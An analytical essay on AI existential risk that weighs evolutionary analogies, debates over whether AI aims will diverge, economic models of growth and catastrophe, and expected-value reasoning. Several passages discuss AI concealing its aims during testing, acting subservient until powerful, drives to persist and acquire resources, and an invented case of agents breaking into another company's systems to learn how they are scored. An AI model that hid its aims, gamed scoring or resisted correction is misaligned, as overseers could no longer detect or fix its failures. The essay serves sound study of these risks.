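| Other animals | Human minds | Animals have wants and can suffer | Many species lost, while some multiplied |
| Foraging | Farming | Yes | People ate worse, but there were far more of them |
| Traditional societies | Markets and industry | Yes | Most people became richer, though many communities lost their land or way of life |

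Contraception is the usual example of humans departing from natural selection. Natural selection favoured a desire for sex because sex led to children, and people then found a way to have sex without having children. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies a taste for sugar without providing the energy that made the taste useful. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises their argument as saying that you can infer little about what a mind will want in new conditions from the process that shaped it.

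Natural selection has no interests, so it lost nothing when people began to use contraception. Humans also did very well by its criterion, reproduction, for as long as extra output mostly led to more people. Someone who studied humans in 1700 could have wrongly concluded from their behaviour that they wanted as many surviving children as possible. The most worrying part of the comparison with AI is that, if it holds, a system's aims could look right for a long time and turn out to be wrong only when the system has the means to pursue them differently.

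Commenters on Hanson's essay disagreed about whether anyone could have predicted such departures. Falk Lieder thinks so, because a creature with limited brainpower needs simple signals that it is achieving something useful, such as a sweet taste, and anything that closely imitates the signal will fool it. Developers might therefore be able to predict similar failures in AI and prevent them. Erich Grunewald replied that this argument works for sucralose but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasticism. He thinks the theory might tell us to expect failures without telling us which ones, which would be of limited use to someone trying to build a safe system.

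Humans' effect on other animals fits the danger argument better, because the animals had something to lose. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, describes the history of life as one species outcompeting another "over and over again", and expects machines eventually to leave biological humans far behind. He compares people to ants in a field where builders with nothing against the ants put up an art gallery. He also notes that humans evolved gradually, with no child vastly more intelligent than its parents. The outcome for other species was still drastic, so the danger doesn't require the sudden jump that Hanson thought so unlikely.

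A reader of *Surprised by Brains* noted that humans have driven some species towards extinction while others have flourished. Many of the species that flourished were useful to people, and a large population does not guarantee good lives, as the conditions on many chicken farms show. But other animals did not design humans and could not influence what humans would want.

Farming harmed people in a different way. Yudkowsky describes it as replacing well-nourished foragers with a hundred times as many badly nourished farmers, whose surplus crops later went to tax collectors. If he is right, a change can raise total output enormously while making the average person worse off, even without a new kind of mind. Some foragers learned to farm, while others lost their land to farmers.

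Industry eventually made the people who took part in it much richer, though some gained late and others not at all. Industrial states also conquered many societies that had not industrialised. Still, people in poorer countries could learn the new methods, and many of their descendants are now rich.

In these cases, the people or animals on the older side did best when they could adopt the new method or when the new process depended on them. The worst losses fell on those for whom neither was true, as with many wild animals. The old and new processes optimised for different things in almost every case, so that difference doesn't distinguish the good outcomes from the bad.

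### Breeding instead of natural selection

The largest difference between AGI and the earlier cases is that AI developers can at least try to look ahead, inspect the systems they build and correct mistakes, whereas natural selection could do none of these.

*The Selfish Machine*, an essay by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, uses the difference to argue against the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argues that AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection, because they vary, later versions inherit features from earlier ones, and the most successful get copied and developed further. He finds this extremely worrying because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.

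Boudry accepts that AI systems meet the conditions but points out that dogs meet them too. Most dogs are friendly because breeders select against aggression and owners usually put down dogs that attack people. He argues that an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. AI is still domesticated by this test, because people decide which systems to develop and release. So far people have mostly selected for friendliness, to the point that users complain that some chatbots are boring.

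This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it has two limits. First, control over reproduction could weaken. Companies already use AI systems to help build the next ones, and a company under competitive pressure may select for profitable work over good character. Second, AI could be dangerous without any natural selection. Boudry's point about dogs doesn't address a separate argument, known as instrumental convergence, which a scholarly paper also called *The Selfish Machine* sets aside. Staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might do both even if nobody had selected it for selfishness.

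### Good behaviour and good aims

Breeders and developers can select only for what they can observe. Developers train an AI system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, but many different aims could produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI "may act subservient while it's young and dumb" and, once it has the power, pursue some distorted substitute for what its makers wanted.

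Testing an AI system reveals little about its aims if a system with bad aims would hide them perfectly, but it is informative if such a system would sometimes slip. Suppose a system has either the aims its developers want or different aims that it usually hides. If a system with different aims never slips in a test, a thousand clean tests leave the odds between the two possibilities unchanged. If it slips in 1 per cent of tests, independently each time, 300 clean tests multiply the odds that the system has the intended aims by about 20. Present systems make plenty of visible mistakes, which is reassuring in this respect, but the argument is about systems that would be much more capable.

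Even a visible slip can be hard to interpret. In an invented example, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test break into another company's computers to find out how the testers are scoring them. The developer then stops the agents and changes their training.

Such a case would show that a system can behave in ways its developer did not want, with serious results. The developer wanted to measure the agents' abilities, but the agents would have treated the scoring as something to investigate by any available means. Someone who expects training to instil a desire for high scores, rather than for whatever the scores are supposed to measure, would have predicted something like this.

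The incident would be much weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting aims hostile to people. A high score is close to what training rewards, so the agents' behaviour would be more like a taste for sucralose than a wish to be rid of humanity. One incident in an unusual setting also can't show what the same systems would pursue elsewhere. Boudry could add that people controlled what happened next, since the developer stopped the agents and changed their training, but that control would have come after the damage. Selection of this kind works only while people can detect a failure and recover from it. Training against the failures they detect could remove the underlying aim, or it could merely teach a system to hide it.

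The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss what they call the alignment survival story, in which AI systems become extremely powerful but don't destroy humanity because people succeed in giving them human values. One challenge they list is that AI systems may form conflicting goals.

### If values change in every era

Hanson thinks the argument about AI aims, if it worked, would apply to all our descendants. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter about AI risk by Muehlhauser and Salamon, he replaced the words for machines and AI with "descendant" in a passage warning that machines might destroy what humans value. The warning made just as much sense. What matters, he wrote, is that descendants could have greater capacities and different values, whether they are made of metal or meat. Parents have worried about this since ancient times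 and have tried to pass their values on to their children.

Hanson's 2025 essay makes the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a big, more powerful "them", and can't predict what changed creatures will want, their argument implies that "they" will kill "us", whoever they are. Hanson considers this absurd. He also doubts three claims he thinks the argument needs: that happiness is rare among possible minds, that a mind's training tells us nothing about its later wants, and that people can influence AI only at the start. People could instead spend a long period observing what AI systems do and rewarding the behaviour they like.

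The last doubt is the most important because people have many chances to correct AI if it improves over decades, as they do with laws and companies, but few if it improves within months.

Values have changed before. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts a conversation in which Hanson says that farmers' values replaced foragers' values, and that people partly returned to foragers' values as they got richer. Katja, who argues the other side, separates deep values from shallow ones. She wouldn't mind coming to enjoy different foods, as long as she still wanted to eat food she enjoys. She worries about AIs that want only profit. Hanson replies that people already want profit, and she answers that they want it mainly as a means to other things, such as being liked.

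Her distinction suggests why AI might differ from earlier descendants. Foragers, farmers and office workers all have human brains, and most of them love their children, enjoy company and fear pain. An AI system need not share any of this. Hanson sees less of a difference, because he thinks culture makes human desires very pliable. The partial return of forager values is some evidence against his view, since it suggests that something in people stayed the same through thousands of years of farming.

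The other obvious difference is speed. Hanson doesn't see why calendar time should matter, rather than the number of events that the creatures involved live through. This may be reasonable for someone judging the whole future, but people alive today would experience a change of regime in calendar time. For them, losing their lives or property to AI within a decade would be very different from having great-grandchildren who seem strange to them.

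In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that future AIs are "literally our descendants" and that fighting them would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". He writes that natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, however different those descendants are. But people who use contraception already do not treat evolutionary success as a goal. AI systems also carry none of our genes, so they are descendants only in the sense that a culture or a company can have descendants, and people often judge such descendants by what they do.

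In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the disagreement. People who fear AIs more than future humans think AIs are more likely to kill people and seize power, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson rejects both beliefs. If he is right, and ordinary human values would drift just as far, then AI isn't uniquely worrying, but it could still be dangerous. Someone who cares about the distant future would then have reason to worry about human descendants as well, and to look for ways to influence both.

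Tomasik considers whether it's prejudiced to prefer our own values. He thinks we should care about an AI's goals for the AI's own sake, but points out that someone who didn't prefer some values to others would have no reason to prefer any outcome. He also doesn't assume that a future under human control would be kind, since people could create a great deal of suffering too. So "our values" in the fourth premise is less definite than it sounds, as people share a wish not to be killed but disagree about much else.

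### How much history can support

The danger argument doesn't depend on its first premise. An AGI with its own aims could be dangerous whatever caused farming and industry, and even if it didn't change the growth rate. The third premise is close to true by definition, because the intellectual work that AGI could do includes planning and design. The argument depends mostly on the claim that AGI's aims would by default differ from ours.

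That claim is easier to accept than it first appears, because it includes the words "by default". Tomasik says that an AI would not advance our values unless people programmed it to, which hardly anyone disputes. But developers are trying to do this, so the risk depends on how likely they are to fail, and on whether people would notice a failure before AI systems became powerful enough to stop them from correcting it.

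Natural selection producing human minds is the only clear historical case of one optimiser producing another that optimises for something else. Natural selection could not try to prevent this. People have often tried to shape other minds, as parents and dog breeders do, and have often succeeded fairly well. But children start with human brains, and dogs never become more capable than their breeders. AGI would be the first case in which makers try to control the aims of a non-human mind that may surpass them.

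The analogy is good evidence that an optimisation process can produce a mind whose aims differ from what the process selects for, and that the difference can stay hidden for a very long time, but it tells us little about how often this would happen when the makers can see what they're doing. A person who puts the chance at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 90 per cent can both accept everything above about evolution, farming and industry. To narrow their disagreement, researchers would need to find out what training does to an AI system's aims, and the systems capable enough to study for this are only a few years old.

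## Whether slower growth is safer

The forum commenter thought the straight-line future would be safer because progress would come in small steps and people would stay in control throughout. Small steps do give people time to notice and correct mistakes. But they also take longer, which exposes humanity for more years to any danger that could destroy it in an ordinary year. Which effect is larger depends on where the danger comes from.

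### Danger that lasts and danger that passes

State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. Two countries that aim nuclear missiles at each other run this risk every year, even if neither invents anything new. Transition risk comes from a change, such as switching on an AI system whose effects nobody can predict, and it ends if people survive the change.

Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe each year. The chance of surviving is then about 90 per cent over 100 years, 37 per cent over 1,000 and 5 per cent over 3,000. If only far more advanced technology could end the danger, a civilisation growing by 2 per cent a year would probably suffer a catastrophe before developing it.

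Transition risk can reverse the comparison. Suppose the transition to AGI carries a 15 per cent risk if it takes five years and a 5 per cent risk if it takes fifty, and that the yearly risk of 0.1 per cent ends when the transition is complete. The chance of survival is about 85 per cent on the fast route and 90 per cent on the slow one. If the slow route took 500 years and still carried a 5 per cent transition risk, the chance of survival would fall to 58 per cent. With these invented figures, the slow route is safer if it takes less than about 116 years.

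### Why a richer society might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turn this comparison into a general model. They start with state risk alone. The hazard rate h, which is the chance of catastrophe per year, depends only on the level of technology A. The chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−H), where H adds up the hazard over the whole future:

H = ∫ (h(A) / Ȧ) dA

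Here h(A) is the danger of living at technology level A, and 1/Ȧ is how long civilisation spends there. Faster growth shortens the time spent at every level and changes nothing else, so it can't raise H. It brings forward both dangerous inventions and the inventions that make those dangers manageable, although people living through the acceleration might think it raises the risk because they would see the dangerous inventions arrive sooner.

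Faster growth helps only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If the hazard doesn't fall fast enough, the cumulative hazard H is infinite and catastrophe is certain, though a permanent acceleration can sometimes make H finite. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays at its current level forever, so catastrophe eventually happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life may have been safer then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

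A stagnant civilisation could still survive for a very long time, however. By one estimate, the risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. If a civilisation stopped advancing while its own technology added no more risk than that, it could expect to last for hundreds of thousands of years. Stagnation is therefore an urgent danger only if present technology is already dangerous.

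So far nothing explains why the hazard would fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore let society give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning risky production or paying for pandemic detection. If x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, the hazard is

h = k · A^α · x^β

where k is a constant. In their main simulation α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard, while giving up half of consumption cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and spends the whole gain on safety consumes as much as before and faces half the hazard. The model assumes that people can always make this trade, which requires β to be larger than α.

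Richer people are more willing to trade consumption for safety because they value extra consumption less and have a better future to lose. The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. If a person's consumption doubles, a further dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

In the simulation, a poor society at first spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, they start spending on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a term they often use for pollution that gets worse and then better as a country develops. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and technology grows by 2 per cent a year. The hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks around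 the middle of this century at a little under 0.2 per cent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, starting from today, is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

These results hold only if γ is above 1, and the simulation sets it at 1.5. Catastrophe is certain if γ is 1, because the hazard falls too slowly for its sum over time to stay finite, and also if γ is below 1, because the hazard settles at a constant level.

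Safety in this model also becomes very expensive. The simulation's figures imply that consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 per cent a year, because people spend an ever larger share of what they could consume on staying alive. Even then, the hazard falls by only about 0.4 per cent of its value each year. The 65 per cent figure therefore depends on people continuing to give up an enormous amount of consumption for centuries.

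Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. They think this greatly underestimates the total, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of safety measures with other purposes. Low spending today fits their model, in which people spend nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, but it is no evidence that people will spend more later.

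### When faster growth raises the risk

Faster growth lowers total risk in the model because safety policy responds to new technology and greater wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster growth raises risk because policy depends only on time. The hazard at time t is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1+t)², which represents the effect of safety policy. If technology grows as the square root of 1+t, the cumulative hazard H is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1+t)^1.5, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

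The best case for the commenter's claim is that treaties, inspectorates and public understanding may take decades to develop, however rich a society is. If so, slow growth gives them time to catch up, which keeps people in control.

The model also assumes that people spend the right amount on safety by their own standards, even if they care little about the distant future. There is reason to doubt this. In slides from February 2026 for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones notes that Americans in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of 0.3 per cent. He also values preventing one death at $10 million, a usual American figure, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If AI poses a 1 per cent risk of death over two decades, that would justify spending about 5 per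 cent of GDP a year, even without counting future generations.

Jones's calculation leaves out how well the spending would work, so it doesn't give the right budget. But he asks whether society is "massively underinvesting", and he points out that AI companies don't bear the full risk they impose on everyone else. He suggests taxing AI chips and using the money to subsidise safety research.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also concerns the case where all technology accelerates together. If people speed up the engineering of viruses but not vaccines, risk can rise even though growth is faster. Speeding up vaccines and discouraging dangerous virus research may therefore do more for safety than any change in the overall pace of technology.

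If all the danger comes from transitions, the effect of speed depends on how the yearly hazard responds to it. In their model, the hazard is proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress and ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to it. The table shows the effect of moving through the same range of technology twice as fast with safety policy unchanged.

| ζ | Hazard per year | Time spent | Total hazard |
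|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | Halves | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Halves | Unchanged |
| 2 | Quadruples | Halves | Doubles |

When ζ is 1, the danger from developing technology depends on how many experiments people run, not how quickly they run them. Stopping for good avoids the danger from the remaining experiments, but delaying the same experiments does not reduce it.

A safety policy that responds to speed can make acceleration safer. Once people have started paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 3 if β and γ are both 2. This calculation assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but protective equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their formula gives too much weight to this sharing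 of safety measures, and conclude only that faster growth may raise or lower transition risk.

Nobody has measured ζ for AI. It would be above 1 if haste led companies to train each new system before they had learned from the failures of the last. It would be closer to 1 if better AI sped up safety research as much as everything else. The danger that a new optimiser won't share its makers' values is mostly a transition risk, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results on state risk give little reason to hurry its introduction.

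### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Even if faster growth is more dangerous, people might reasonably accept some danger in return for its benefits. Jones calculates how much danger in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to illustrate the trade-off.

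Americans value a year of life at around $250,000, about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. The risk from another year of AI therefore costs 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of one year's. The gain is 10 per cent of one year's consumption, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to their consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the cost then equals the gain.

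How long they should use the AI depends on γ. If γ is 1, they should use it for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

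In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the technology. The table gives the highest risk worth taking when the alternative is to stay at 2 per cent growth.

| γ | For growth of 10% a year | For immediate infinite consumption | For growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

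When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling and Americans are already fairly close to it, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. People in poor countries, who gain much more from extra consumption, would accept larger risks. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because they are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. In the last column, AI raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

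Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction in this model. If AI raises only consumption, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would eliminate an endless future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent in one of Jones's examples, even with γ at 3. That result assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI, which is hard to accept for the very long run. If slower research would eventually find the same treatments, AI only makes them available sooner, and avoiding a delay of a few centuries could not justify a 90 per cent chance of losing everyone who might ever live.

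Jones also assumes that a world without AI faces no extinction risk. If ordinary growth carries a yearly risk of extinction that AI could end, people should accept more risk from AI than his table suggests. He leaves out safety research, and notes that it may be best to wait until such research has reduced the risk from AI as far as it can.

### Danger without an economic boom

Nuclear weapons made it possible to destroy much of civilisation within hours, yet American output per person stayed close to its 2 per cent trend. This is a counterexample to the arguments so far, which treat growth as the source of danger, or at least as a sign of it.

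In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones writes that the weak links that delay AI's benefits "may actually speed up the risks", since breaking one link can do great damage. An AI system that excels at software engineering may add little to output, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In his slides, he imagines someone using AI to design a virus deadlier than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months. He suggests that nuclear weapons are manageable because so few people have them.

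Attackers have weak links too, because someone who designs a virus on a computer still has to make it, test it and spread it. The same shortage of skilled workers that delays new medicines would delay such a plot. Jones's point is therefore stronger for attacks that take place entirely on computers. Defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses there, but an attacker needs only one that they missed.

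Yudkowsky goes further and predicts 5 per cent growth followed by sudden death, in which the world "gets transformed into paperclips". Making paperclips is a standard example of a goal that would be worthless to people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* traces the prediction to a 2021 discussion with Christiano. On this view, AI becomes overwhelmingly capable before companies have had time to use it across the economy. The paper's own chart of human extinction is slightly different, with growth rising to perhaps 5 or 6 per cent by 2030 and output falling to zero in 2031.

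If Yudkowsky is right, ordinary growth is not reassuring, because the economy would look normal until the last moment. Economic data therefore can't test his prediction, and another decade of 2 per cent growth would not count against it.

In the same paper, the ecological economist Daniel O'Neill and four colleagues argue that the *pursuit* of growth makes AI dangerous. Companies that compete for profit and speed have poor incentives to be careful, and they fear that developers in such an economy would in effect train AI to seek endless growth. O'Neill and his colleagues propose limiting resource use, putting AI under common ownership, and favoring tools over systems that act on their own.

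The point about incentives also applies if growth stays constant, since companies can race each other just as hard in an economy growing at 2 per cent a year. The claim about training is weaker, because developers reward AI systems for completing particular tasks, and it's unclear how the goal of raising GDP would get from the economy into a model.

### Time to correct mistakes

The main advantage of slow change is still that it gives people more chances to correct their mistakes with AI. Jones thinks his weak links may provide the time, and in his slides he recommends using the intervening years to prepare. According to Princeton's summary of his February talk with Tonetti, a 75-year delay before explosive growth could allow humanity to deal with AI's existential risks. But they simulate a delay in output, and if dangerous abilities arrive before the economic benefits, people will have much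 less than 75 years.

Some writers therefore want to slow AI development itself. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States should stop treating AGI as a race with China. They warn that a country might lose the race, provoke a war by racing, or win and then lose control of the AI. If AI far beyond human ability developed slowly, states and societies might be able to adapt. They recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with other countries, and see no sign yet that China is determined to race.

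The main political objection is that whoever slows down will lose. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg's call for measures that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. They reply that only one side can win such a race, and it may not be the United States. Fear of falling behind could also push governments to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, or to attack before a rival gets too strong.

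This answer gives both countries a reason to prefer a joint slowdown, but not a way to trust each other. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals could misjudge each other's strength and stumble into war. The same difficulty would make an agreement to slow down hard to verify, though Rendall and colleagues think AGI might eventually help monitor arms control.

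Delay also has drawbacks for people alive today. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research could give the average person several more decades of healthy life, and many people would die waiting for it. State risk also continues during a delay. At 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. That loss is worth accepting if the delay cuts the risk from AI from 10 per cent to 8, but not if companies then run the same experiments they would have run anyway.

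How long a pause should last therefore depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Tom Houlden calculated the best length in *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a forum post that extends Jones's model. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of pauses and linked to a corrected version, which favours a pause in some cases.

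## How to act when unsure which view is right

Someone who gives the accelerating view a one in five chance has to decide what to work on, or where to give money, before finding out whether it is true. If the future's value and the risk of losing it are high in the same worlds, they can't correctly estimate what is at stake by averaging each over both views and multiplying the averages.

### Why the averages mislead

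The following example uses invented credences, values and risks for the two views. Value means what the future is worth if no existential catastrophe occurs, and expected loss is credence times value times risk.

| | Credence | Value | Risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating view | 20% | 100 | 20% | 4.0 |
| Straight-line view | 80% | 1 | 2% | 0.016 |

The expected loss is about 4.0. Multiplying the average value (20.8) by the average risk (5.6 per cent) gives about 1.2, which is too low because most of the risk falls on the future worth 100, not on a future of average value.

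If p is the credence in the accelerating view, the difference between the two answers is

p × (1 − p) × (difference in value) × (difference in risk)

which here is 0.2 × 0.8 × 99 × 0.18, or about 2.85. Statisticians call this quantity the covariance of value and risk. It is zero if the two futures are equally valuable or equally risky. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Averages multiplied | True expected loss | True loss divided by the estimate |
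|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Accelerating future worth 1 million | 11,200 | 40,000 | 3.6 |
| Accelerating future worth 10 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 2.7 |
| Accelerating future worth 1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 1 |
| Risk of 20% on both views | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Credence of 50% in the accelerating view | 5.6 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| Credence of 5% in the accelerating view | 0.17 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| The two risks swapped | 3.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

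Making the accelerating future worth a million instead of 100 raises the loss enormously but hardly changes the error. Almost all the value was already in that future, so the risk to that value was already close to 20 per cent, rather than the average of 5.6 per cent. The error is larger when the accelerating view is unlikely, because the straight-line view then lowers the average risk further. In the last row, where slow growth is the more dangerous path, the averages exaggerate the loss. Slow growth could be more dangerous if most of the danger builds up year by year.

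In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes the problem as "a subtle form of correlation" between risks and the value of the future. If people can build AI that far surpasses humanity, it would be more dangerous with the wrong aims and could achieve much more with the right ones. He suggests that a high ceiling on technology in general could also increase both several risks and the value of the best futures.

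The correlation matters when comparing dangers. Ord ranks them by how much each adds to total existential risk. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Total existential risk*, this method assumes that catastrophes differ in probability but not in severity. That is usually reasonable, because any existential catastrophe destroys most of a good future's value. But suppose the risks in the example come from AI, and engineered diseases carry a risk of 5.6 per cent on both views. The two dangers then add equally to total risk, yet the expected loss from AI is 3.4 times as large. Ord concludes that his method gives too little weight to work on AI risk, then sets the issue aside for the rest of the book.

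### From correlation to AI safety

The forum commenter drew a similar conclusion and was unsure whether the idea was original. The argument for giving extra weight to AI safety has four premises:

1. **Credence.** The accelerating view has a reasonable chance of being true.
2. **Concentration of value.** The future is worth much more if it is.
3. **Concentration of risk.** The future is also in more danger if it is.
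4. **Ability to make a difference.** People can reduce that danger by working on it now.

If a project helps on only one view, its value is the credence in that view times the value of the future on that view times the reduction in risk. In the example, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.2 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.2 on the accelerating view and 0.8 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.008 on the straight-line view. Work aimed at the straight-line future would have to reduce risk by 25 times as much to be equally valuable.

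The existing level of risk is not part of this calculation and matters only because it affects how much risk people can remove. Nobody can cut a 2 per cent risk by three percentage points, and a larger risk may offer more easy ways to reduce it. If the same effort removed a tenth of whatever risk exists, work for the accelerating future would be 250 times as valuable.

The conclusion depends most on the second premise, which is also the weakest. If value has a ceiling that both paths reach, slow growth alone does not make the future worth much less. If the two futures are equally valuable, a percentage point of risk matters four times as much on the straight-line view, because that view is four times as likely. Work for the accelerating future would then be more valuable only if that future's greater risk were also easier to reduce. If the same effort still removed a tenth of either risk,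 work for the accelerating future would be 2.5 times as valuable, rather than 250 times.

The commenter thought the fourth premise might also favour the accelerating view, because strong forces that keep growth on its trend could also cancel out people's efforts to change the future. But very fast change could leave too little time to act. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill imagines the past hundred years of technology arriving in ten. In that scenario, the bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the Manhattan Project starts, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts little more than a day. People would not think any faster, and institutions would not work any faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed his colleagues would have made riskier decisions with one day instead of 13.

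This is a reason to prepare early, since people in such a decade would make poor decisions about dangers they had never considered. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover, new weapons, the concentration of power and the permanent lock-in of values among the challenges to prepare for. But work done now has to be useful in conditions nobody has seen. If it reduced risk by less than a twenty-fifth as much as the same money could in the straight-line future, the ranking in the example would reverse.

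### When the most optimistic model always wins

In *Assumptions about the far future and cause priority*, a third character, Clara, gives equal weight to Alice's model of endless exponential growth and Bob's model of a burst followed by a plateau. She compares the total value of the future in each, decides that Bob's is far larger, and joins him in supporting safety. With the essay's figures, her choice is correct if Bob's future is worth more than eight times as much as Alice's.

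Clara's first reason is that Alice's growth is too slow ever to come near Bob's plateau. This is hard to believe, because value would have to grow by less than a ten-millionth of 1 per cent a year to stay below a plateau of 10³⁰ times today's level for 100 billion years. Her other reason, that Alice has probably failed to allow for an eventual slowdown, is better.

Jc_Mourrat, who wrote the essay, then has Alice revise her model to claim only that value will always grow by *at least* 3 per cent a year. This is a weaker claim, so Jc_Mourrat argues that Clara should trust it more. But it also guarantees that Alice predicts a larger future than Bob, because she can accept whatever burst he predicts and insist that growth continues at 3 per cent afterwards. Clara's method therefore amounts roughly to picking the most optimistic model available.

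After 100 billion years at 3 per cent, value would be today's level multiplied by a number with about 1.3 billion digits. If Clara gives this a one in a trillion chance, its expected value has only 12 fewer digits. The commenter's argument has the same problem. Anyone who shifts attention from the straight-line future to the accelerating one because it is worth more would have to shift it again to Alice's, where the essay's figures favour growth over safety. Jc_Mourrat also cites Bostrom's speculation that unknown physics might allow an exponential cascade of new universes full of happy beings, and wonders what someone who strictly follows expected value would do about it.

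However, growth isn't necessarily the better choice even if the future grows endlessly. In Alice's model, growth does nine times as much good as safety, but only if a 1 per cent gain today still makes a 1 per cent difference billions of years from now. If Clara thinks the chance of that is below one in nine, even assuming growth never ends, she should still choose safety. Optimistic models can therefore account for most of the value in the calculation without changing which option comes out best.

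Jc_Mourrat also questions the use of expected value itself. A person who makes many small, independent bets can rely on luck averaging out, but there is only one long-term future to bet on. This objection defeats the defence of expected value that relies on averaging, but not the usual defence, which applies even to a single bet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected amount of some quantity. That quantity need not be the total value of the future. It can have an upper limit, which would stop remote possibilities of enormous value from dominating. But a low limit would also weaken the second premise, because the two futures would count almost equally.

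Assigning a view a low probability only partly limits its influence on a decision. In the example, the accelerating view accounts for half the expected loss even if its probability is one in a thousand. If its future were worth 10³⁰ instead of 100, a probability of one in 10³¹ would give the same result, and evidence about growth would hardly matter. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) lists tiny probabilities of enormous value among the problems for which philosophers have no good theory.

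The case for AI safety doesn't have to depend on such numbers. If the accelerating future is worth 10 instead of 100, and has a credence of 20 per cent, reducing its risk by one percentage point is still worth 2.5 times as much as doing so for the straight-line future. Differences in cost could outweigh that advantage, so the decision would depend on ordinary evidence about which projects work.

### Splitting resources by credence

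Maximising expected value usually means putting everything into the best option, but the best option can change with each new argument about the distant future. Jc_Mourrat expects beliefs on the subject to move almost like random noise, and imagines a charity that spends 0.1 per cent of world output a year, all of it on safety for ten years, then all on growth for ten, then on safety again. Funding both equally throughout would probably achieve more.

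Besides wasting projects, switching may lead people who work on health in poor countries to leave a community that regards their work as negligible. If someone then finds a convincing argument for growth, few people who can act on it will remain. The argument is also less likely to appear, because the people who might have thought of it no longer talk to those it would persuade.

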